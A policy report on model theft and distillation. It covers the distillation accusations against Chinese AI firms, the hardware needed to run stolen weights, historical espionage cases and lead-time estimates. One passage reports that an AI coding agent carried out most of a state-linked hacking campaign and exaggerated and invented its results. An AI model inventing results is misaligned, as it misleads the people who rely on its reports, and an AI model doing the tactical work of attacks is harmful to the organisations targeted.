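A developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation, as Toner told the Senate, but it can use distillation to speed up or skip parts of making its own. The distiller gets neither the teacher's weights nor its training recipe. The teacher's answers contain little about how its developer cleaned the data and arranged the training, or about which ideas failed. The distiller still needs a reasonably good model to start from, along with chips and engineers.

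The copy is also uneven, because a student improves most on the kinds of task that the distiller asked about. The effect on long tasks is especially uncertain. CNAS expects that using an American model as a grader affects problems that take ten thousand tokens to solve very differently from those that take ten million.

These limits affect the two kinds of defensive programme differently. Only its operators can query a missile-warning model, so an outsider would have to break in first. A flaw-finding model is useful only if many software owners can query it. Anthropic's limits on who can use Mythos Preview should make millions of questions from a distiller hard to hide. But a distiller who wants coding and security skills can also query general models that are sold to the public.

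### The accusations of 2026 and China's reply

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy abilities from Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

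| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and none of the three companies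 had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

The American government made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

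On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued joint advisory AA26-251A on distillation campaigns by China-based AI companies against US ones (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their central claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy".

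The agencies listed which American models each company had used. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The list links DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models to a campaign against several American models, including GPT-5. But R1, the release that made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. GPT-5's answers can therefore only have gone into later DeepSeek versions, although answers from older models might have contributed to R1.

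The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed them.

Anthropic and OpenAI made further disclosures later that month. Anthropic attributed seven distillation campaigns to laboratories based in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI then said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, though some requests may have failed. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

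When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, The Straits Times reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. An embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions.

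China is right that distillation is common, and the three agencies acknowledge that the technique is legitimate. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers over their training material. These points do not answer the more specific charge of using fraudulent accounts, evading regional restrictions and breaching the terms of service.

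There is clear evidence that distillation from American models took place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported campaigns against their services, and Chinese researchers have openly published work based on OpenAI's answers. How much each accused company took is less certain, because the figures come from its competitors' private records and from the US government, which is also trying to restrict China's access to chips.

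### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, who estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples totalling 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even if the three companies had shared the extracted text equally, each share would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude".

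That overstates the comparison. An equal share would be about 50 billion to 130 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the number in R1's examples. But the companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, which at Lambert's rate is roughly 1.4 billion to 3.7 billion tokens, fewer than in R1's examples. MiniMax's share would be well over 100 billion. These are only the campaigns that Anthropic caught, so the true totals may be much larger. Still, Anthropic's figures support a strong claim about MiniMax far better than one about DeepSeek.

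Volume doesn't show how much a model improved, so CNAS relies on indirect evidence. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. It also cites Chinese researchers and engineers who describe the practice as widespread or as a shortcut the industry depends on. Another source is a set of Epoch AI tests in which distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. China also has a relatively small industry for expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere.

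This evidence suggests that distillation helps, but doesn't show how much. A company would pay for queries that helped only a little if they were cheap enough. Developers can also make up for a shortage of expert-written data with data from their own models. CNAS acknowledges that test scores are similarly ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, which could be because distillers copied the skills that are easiest to extract or because Chinese companies worked hardest on the skills customers pay for.

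Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign. The gain probably varies with the skill being copied, the model's design and how well the company can use the data. Toner concludes that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main factor in the Chinese companies' progress. She considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. Her view fits the public evidence better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies may have secret evidence for that claim, but a campaign's size and organisation show how much a company wanted the data, not how much the data improved its models.

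A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. With S as the score on a set of tests, distillation's share of the progress since the company's previous model would be

share = (S_with − S_without) / (S_with − S_previous)

If the previous model scored 50, the new one 70 and the version without distilled data 64, the share would be 30%. If nothing replaces the distilled data in the second run, the test exaggerates the company's dependence, because a company cut off from Claude would buy or generate other data. A fairer test would use the best substitute the company could get for the same money.

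CNAS considers such a test not feasible for now. Analysts have neither the Chinese company's starting model nor its private data, and the distilled answers are spread across several American providers. The training would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments instead.

Anthropic may be able to run an experiment that would be more informative than another count of accounts. If it has kept the exchanges it attributes to MiniMax, it could fine-tune an open-weight model on them and compare the result with the same model fine-tuned on an equal amount of other data. This would not reproduce MiniMax's full training, but it would show how much 13 million exchanges can improve a model.

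### From commercial copies to the Chinese military

The alleged route to military use has three steps. A company uses distilled data to improve a commercial model, the armed forces or their contractors adopt that model, and the distilled abilities improve a military system.

The second step is the best documented. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation cited by Just Security, found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Just Security also cites a CSET study that examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts and found that China's policy of military-civil fusion creates regular channels from commercial laboratories to the armed forces. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek. American officials go further and say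 that DeepSeek has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations.

A procurement contract shows that the military wanted a system. It does not show that the system works, that it is in service, or that DeepSeek took part. DeepSeek released R1 openly, so a contractor could have used it without asking.

Nobody has publicly shown the third step, that a Chinese military system performs better because of something a developer distilled from an American model. The evidence for the first two steps also concerns partly different companies. The military contracts involve DeepSeek, while about four fifths of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came from MiniMax.

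Missile warning and air defence are unlikely to gain much from distillation, because they depend on sensor recordings that a commercial language model cannot supply. Cyber operations could more plausibly benefit, because the distillers sought coding and reasoning skills, and Anthropic credits these same general skills for Mythos Preview's success at finding flaws.

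## What a thief needs to use stolen AI work

The Chinese companies accused of distillation already had absorptive capacity, the means to turn what they took into working models. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), absorptive capacity for weapons consists of laboratories, test and production facilities, a skilled workforce and knowledge from earlier projects. For AI, it consists mainly of accelerators (the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that train and run models), electricity, data and engineers. How much of this a thief needs depends on what they stole.

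### Running a model and building one

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run and fine-tune it immediately, without doing any research. An algorithmic insight can't be run, but it helps the thief build one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A thief who had learned this method before its publication could have made each of their later language models much more useful. Some insights are therefore worth more than any single model, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. A thief without these resources could still sell the insight to someone who has them.

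Insights multiply whatever computing power the thief already has:

effective computing = physical computing × efficiency of the methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A year of progress at that rate multiplies efficiency by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power and is a year behind in its methods. Its effective computing is then about 3.6% of the leader's. Stealing all the leader's methods would raise that to 10%, and the developer would need more chips to go any higher.

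The other assets fall between these two or need even less.

| Stolen asset | What it allows | What the thief must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Running and adapting the model | Accelerators, software for running models, a few engineers |
| Algorithmic insights | Building better models | A training cluster, data, a research staff |
| Training data | Training a similar model | A training cluster, engineers and, for military data, similar sensors |
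| Source code and documents | Repeating parts of the developer's work | Engineers who can adapt them to other hardware |
| List of unfixed flaws | Attacking the affected software | Skill at writing exploits, and speed |
| Access to the running model | Using it until the developer closes the account | An internet connection |

The last column can matter a great deal. A start-up in Shanghai could not have bought the Google chips that many of Ding's files described.

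### The hardware for a trillion weights

Developers of closed models do not publish the sizes of those models, so this estimate uses an open-weight model instead. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough to hold the weights.

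K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token. Eight H200s can read about 38 terabytes a second from memory, which limits a single user to about 1,200 tokens a second. Real speeds are much lower, partly because the accelerators have to exchange results, but even 120 tokens a second would be faster than anyone can read.

More users need more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation. K2 has 61 layers and stores 576 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number, which comes to about 70 kilobytes per token. The total is roughly

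memory = 1 terabyte + conversations × tokens per conversation × 70 kilobytes

The table applies this formula to three uses, at an assumed price of $40,000 per accelerator, which includes its share of the server's cost. An agent here is a copy of the model that works through a long task on its own. The agents run on groups of sixteen accelerators, and each group holds its own copy of the weights.

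| Use | H200 accelerators | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 8 | $320,000 |
| 1,000 simultaneous conversations of 10,000 tokens | 16 | $640,000 |
| 10,000 simultaneous agents with 100,000 tokens each | About 900 | $36 million |

These are minimum figures. Moonshot's instructions call for sixteen H200s to run K2 with very long conversations, even for a few users. But a thousand users need only about twice the hardware of one, because they share the same weights. That hardware would cost less than the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. Running a large fleet of agents would take a state or a big company, mainly because long tasks use so much memory.

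This changes little for larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). At one byte per weight, it would need at least 20 H200s, and a hypothetical model with ten trillion weights would need 71, worth about $3 million. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little AI industry can realistically run models on their own hardware but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. Two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power, and the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

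The final training run is only part of that cost. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 900 accelerators in the table could do that in a little over three months at 40% of their rated speed, provided their owner had the data and knew exactly what to do. Finding out what to do takes many failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 also excludes such experiments, and they cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief with the weights avoids both the experiments and the training run, while one with the insights avoids much of the experimenting but still has to pay for the training.

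A stolen model can also do some of the work that would otherwise need skilled people. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The model also exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check them. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the attackers were using its service, which a thief with a copy of the model would not need.

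### Why stolen blueprints often disappoint

Gilli and Gilli make the main scholarly case that theft yields less than people fear. Writing about conventional weapons, they argue that imitation is cheaper than innovation only if the imitator can acquire the necessary industry fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads before the weapon is obsolete. Both conditions were common around 1900, but the growing complexity of weapons has made them rare.

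A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts. Manufacturing tools have become more specialised too. The spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

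Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s, it found few records, and most of the staff who knew the process had left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. Large projects also spread the knowledge across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited one of them would learn only a small part.

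Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more money, foreign investment and stolen data than Germany had. Gilli and Gilli judge that China's aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22 twenty years later.

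Two cases are too few to establish a general law, and a battleship and a stealth fighter differ in more than complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts the argument for the most advanced systems but objects that many technologies that governments fear will spread, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master.

A country's capacity to absorb foreign technology can also grow. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), the Chinese military spends most of its technical effort on adopting and integrating inventions from elsewhere. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes improvements in Chinese weapons to better domestic manufacturing and to foreign technology, some of it obtained by spying. A country with decades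 of such practice should get more out of a stolen design than the Soviet propeller makers did.

### A finished product that copies perfectly

Most of this argument does not apply to model weights. A thief who steals the blueprint for a jet engine still has to build the engine, but a file of weights is already the finished product and can be copied exactly for the price of a hard drive. The developer's engineers may have relied on years of tacit knowledge to train the model, but the thief can use it without understanding why each weight has the value it has.

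Algorithmic insights fit the argument better, though not perfectly. Training a frontier model takes a large organisation, and some of what its staff know is surely tacit. But the developer has to write much of the method down as code so that computers can run it, and some of the best insights are short enough to explain in a conversation.

How easily a thief could use a stolen military model depends on what else the model needs to work. A flaw-finding model works on software and produces text, so a thief with the target's code and enough accelerators has nearly everything needed to use it. An image-recognition model from a captured drone would be harder to use, but an enemy with similar cameras and aircraft could probably adapt it.

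A missile-warning model would give a thief much less. It is built for infrared recordings taken by particular satellites, in certain wavelengths and from certain orbits. The same missile would look different in recordings from another country's sensors, so the model might miss it or raise false alarms. The thief would need satellites, recordings of real launches from those satellites to retrain the model, links to the command system, and crews who knew when to trust a warning. A country that had all of this could probably train its own detector, so the stolen model would be more useful for studying the victim's defence than for building one.

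*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that may be missing in war, where complexity and uncertainty have long hindered ambitious attempts at automation. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) left open whether the leading powers would keep their advantage in military AI. If commercial AI is easy to adapt for military use, it will spread quickly and nobody will stay ahead for long. If military uses prove harder to develop than expected, the leading powers will keep their advantage. General language models have since made rapid spread more likely in cyber operations and office work, but the leading powers still seem more likely to keep their advantage in sensors and weapons.

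### What the Stasi's informants were worth

The best statistical evidence on the value of stolen technology comes from East Germany. Its foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, collected technical information from informants in Western companies and universities, and its database of what they delivered survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to measure the information's effect on the East German economy between 1970 and 1989. The analysis covered 151,627 items across 16 sectors, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

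The outcome is total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper sets out the method. For each sector, they related the change in the gap between West and East over three years to the amount of stolen information that had arrived beforehand:

change in log gap = β × (items received ÷ output) + effects of patents, the initial gap, sector and year

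The estimate of β was −0.049 with output in millions of euros, so more stolen information was associated with a narrowing gap. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information (1.4 items per million euros) was associated with the gap narrowing by about 6.9 percentage points.

The Stasi might have spied hardest in sectors that were going to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used changes that the Stasi had probably not planned, such as the loss of productive informants who retired or changed jobs, and the estimated effect became larger. They also checked whether East German spying appeared to help 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the information, and found no general effect.

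The published study concludes that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the earlier working paper gave a much smaller estimate. It estimated that without espionage the productivity gap, which was 189% in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, which lowers the same ratio by only about 2%.

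Two further results bear on AI. The benefit was greatest in sectors where East Germany was close to the West. The estimated effect per item was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the largest, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge. Most of the benefit also appears to have come from a few items. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The ratings are an imperfect guide, though, since items with a low rating also seemed to help more than average ones.

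Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up", not a strategy for becoming a world leader. It also cites the historian Kristie Macrakis, who says that East Germany copied the IBM 360 mainframe but struggled to make an advanced memory chip. According to the working paper, West German productivity in electronics was still about five times East Germany's in 1989, and would have been more than six times as high without the spying.

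Some historians doubt that the Stasi was so effective. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, and argues that the agency was better at observing than at understanding what it observed. One spy's career isn't enough to refute an analysis of the whole database, but it shows how an agency can collect a lot of information and use little of it.

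The comparison with AI works best for insights, source code and documents. It suggests that Chinese developers close to the frontier would gain more from them than a country just starting out, and that a single good item could be worth more than thousands of files. It works badly for weights, because the Stasi rarely obtained anything that East German factories could use without further work. The study measures civilian industry over years, so it can't show what one theft would do for a weapon.

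### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic project had better information than almost any other beneficiary of espionage. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the project one to two years. David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage.

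These estimates are informed guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but they are small given that the spies delivered a nearly complete design. Soviet physicists could understand and check what they received, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Soviet troops had seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought that this alone had saved about a year.

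An AI developer with stolen insights still needs chips, just as the Soviet bomb programme needed uranium. A training recipe saves time and helps the developer avoid mistakes, but the developer still has to obtain the hardware and run the training. Stolen weights are more like a stolen bomb that the thief can duplicate, and the Soviet case doesn't show how useful that would have been.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

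The closest public test of what a foreign military can do with American weights used ones that Meta had published, so it involved no theft. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights for military questions. They intended the result, ChatBIT, to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to develop airborne jamming strategies.

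The ChatBIT researchers had everything that a thief of weights would have, and at one byte per weight Meta's model would fit on a single accelerator. They lacked military data, so they fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. A Meta executive doubted that so little data could have added much. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether anyone used the system. Meta called the use unauthorised because its terms prohibited military applications, but it had no technical means of stopping anyone who had downloaded the file.

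ChatBIT is weak evidence about the theft of a frontier model, because the Llama model it was built on was small and already dated. It does show that adapting a model is easy but demonstrating its usefulness for military work is harder. Later evidence, such as procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek, mostly concerns Chinese models, and a Chinese military unit that wants a general language model no longer needs an American one.

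A thief therefore gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one. In cyber operations, that advantage was still large in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced as an open-weight model. The test included 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in browsers such as Chrome. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of twenty flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the filters around the closed models, so the comparison is close to what a thief would have but doesn't reflect what ordinary customers experience.

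## How theft changes the balance between rivals

A stolen model loses value over time because it stays the same while the thief's own models improve. The theft's effect on the balance between rivals depends mainly on how far apart they were and how recent the stolen work is. The estimates of that gap given below are all for civilian models.

### A simple model of lead time

Suppose that a rival's best model is as good as the one the leader had L months ago, and that the rival steals a model the leader finished m months ago. The rival immediately moves forward by

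gain = L − m

months, or by nothing if m is larger than L. A rival seven months behind that steals a one-month-old model gains six months. If its own programme continues at the old pace, it will have an equally good model of its own six months later, and the gain will have vanished.

The total benefit grows with the square of L − m because it depends on both the size of the gain and how long it lasts. In this example, a one-month-old model gives more than twice the benefit of a three-month-old one (6² = 36 versus 4² = 16). Any delay in getting the stolen model working also reduces the gain.

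Some of the gain becomes permanent if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research. If the rival's researchers work r times as fast until their own model is equally good, they keep a lasting gain of

(L − m) × (1 − 1/r)

If a rival has six months to make up, a 25% speed-up puts it 1.2 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and tripling its pace puts it four months ahead. The rival could also train the stolen model further, or distil it using unlimited queries and the full output probabilities that commercial services withhold. If it could improve the stolen model as fast as the leader improved the original, the gap would stay at m months. But that would take computing power and methods that the rival does not get from the weights, so the effect of a single theft probably falls between these extremes.

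A thief with lasting access to the leader's network could keep gaining by taking each new model as it appears. A leader that discovers the theft and cuts off the thief's access therefore limits the damage, even though it can't get the first model back.

### Current estimates of the gap

On Epoch AI's index of model ability, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, the lag in cyber skills was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

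The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model from February. On long attacks against simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests.

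Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds two months to that gap, as a personal estimate, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release.

The table applies the first formula to these estimates. The gains are illustrative.

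| Estimate | Gap (L) | Gain from a model one month old | Gain from a model three months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| AISI: open-weight models, cyber skills | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 1–4 months |
| Epoch AI: open-weight models, cyber skills | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 3–4 months |
| ChinaTalk: Chinese and American models | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
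| ChinaTalk: the same, with unreleased models | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |

The open-weight rows apply to a criminal group or a small state, which would use the best open-weight model without theft. The last two rows apply to a Chinese developer.

The true gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the open-weight gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the larger problem is that a difference in scores does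 not convert into months at a fixed rate. When the best models are close to the maximum score on a test, the last few per cent can take a long time to gain.

The gap gives a flaw-finding programme time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Project Glasswing depends on this window. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic finished it would have had the model before most repairs had begun, although other attackers would still have had to wait.

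### What a year of insights is worth

At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a year of insights is equivalent to roughly tripling computing power. A rival with 50,000 accelerators that stole those insights would gain the equivalent of 100,000 more, which would cost $4 billion at $40,000 each.

This does not move the rival forward by a full year, because the leader's progress also comes from larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5-fold while efficiency triples, effective computing grows 13.5-fold, and a threefold gain is worth

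12 × ln 3 / ln 13.5 ≈ 5 months

The tripling rate is very uncertain. The study behind it, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated that better methods halve the necessary computing every five to 14 months. A year of insights could therefore multiply computing power by 1.8 to 5.3, which is worth about three to six months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) also found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs, so a rival with few chips might gain much less than the average rate implies.

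The same formula gives a rough check on an estimate of what China gains from American work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP expects that advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months, and the formula also gives 13. The observed gap is smaller, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. But IFP had little evidence for estimating distillation's share, and stolen insights, cheaper second-hand data sets and ideas spread through gossip would also narrow the gap.

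Insights also spread without theft, so a thief gains only the time until it would have learned them anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. If a method would get out in seven months, stealing it after four months gains the thief only three months. The knowledge that something is possible spreads even faster, and no security measure can protect it once the product is on sale. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's models.

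### Less time for caution

A leader can use its lead to test a model for longer or to slow down. It can delay its progress by as much as its lead before a rival catches up, however it spreads the slowdown. For example, if a leader seven months ahead works at half its normal pace, a rival at full pace will catch up after 14 months, by which time the leader will have delayed its own progress by seven months.

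Stealing one model does not necessarily shorten that period. A rival that can run the stolen model but not improve it is much closer behind in the meantime, but it still needs the same 14 months to catch up through its own research. If the rival can build on a one-month-old stolen model at full pace, the leader can work at half pace for only two months before the rival catches up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and he supports stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even without theft, a lead of seven to nine months is too short for a one-year delay, so Amodei's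 plan also needs coordination with other governments or a larger lead.

ChinaTalk argues that the leader has more room to slow down than this, because a rival that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to distil. Theft would undo this protection, because a thief inside the company does not have to wait for the release. Holding models back also makes the unreleased models more valuable to steal.

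Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist, warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that rivals can distil a commercial model before the Pentagon has finished building it into its own systems. If the United States has a seven-month lead and that work takes six months, the Pentagon keeps only one month of advantage. Elbaum recommends giving the military exclusive access before public release and paying the companies for lost revenue. This could work against distillers, but a spy with access to the company's network could still take the model during the exclusive period.

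It is also unclear whether a larger lead would make the leader more cautious. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A government that thinks this way might use a larger lead to get further ahead.

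Theft also lowers the return on investment. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to develop and earns an extra $300 million a month as long as no competitor offers an equally good one. The developer recovers its costs after five months, so a seven-month lead makes the project worthwhile. If a copy reaches the market after three months, the developer loses money. A state that keeps its copy for military use takes no customers from the developer, so this loss falls mainly on developers whose work reappears in competing products.

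### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), presents the best-known mathematical model of how competition affects caution. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

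If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or 1 if this is larger than 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. A third team raises the risk to 67%. A theft that gives an outsider the means to compete can therefore increase the danger even if the original rivals stay equally far apart.

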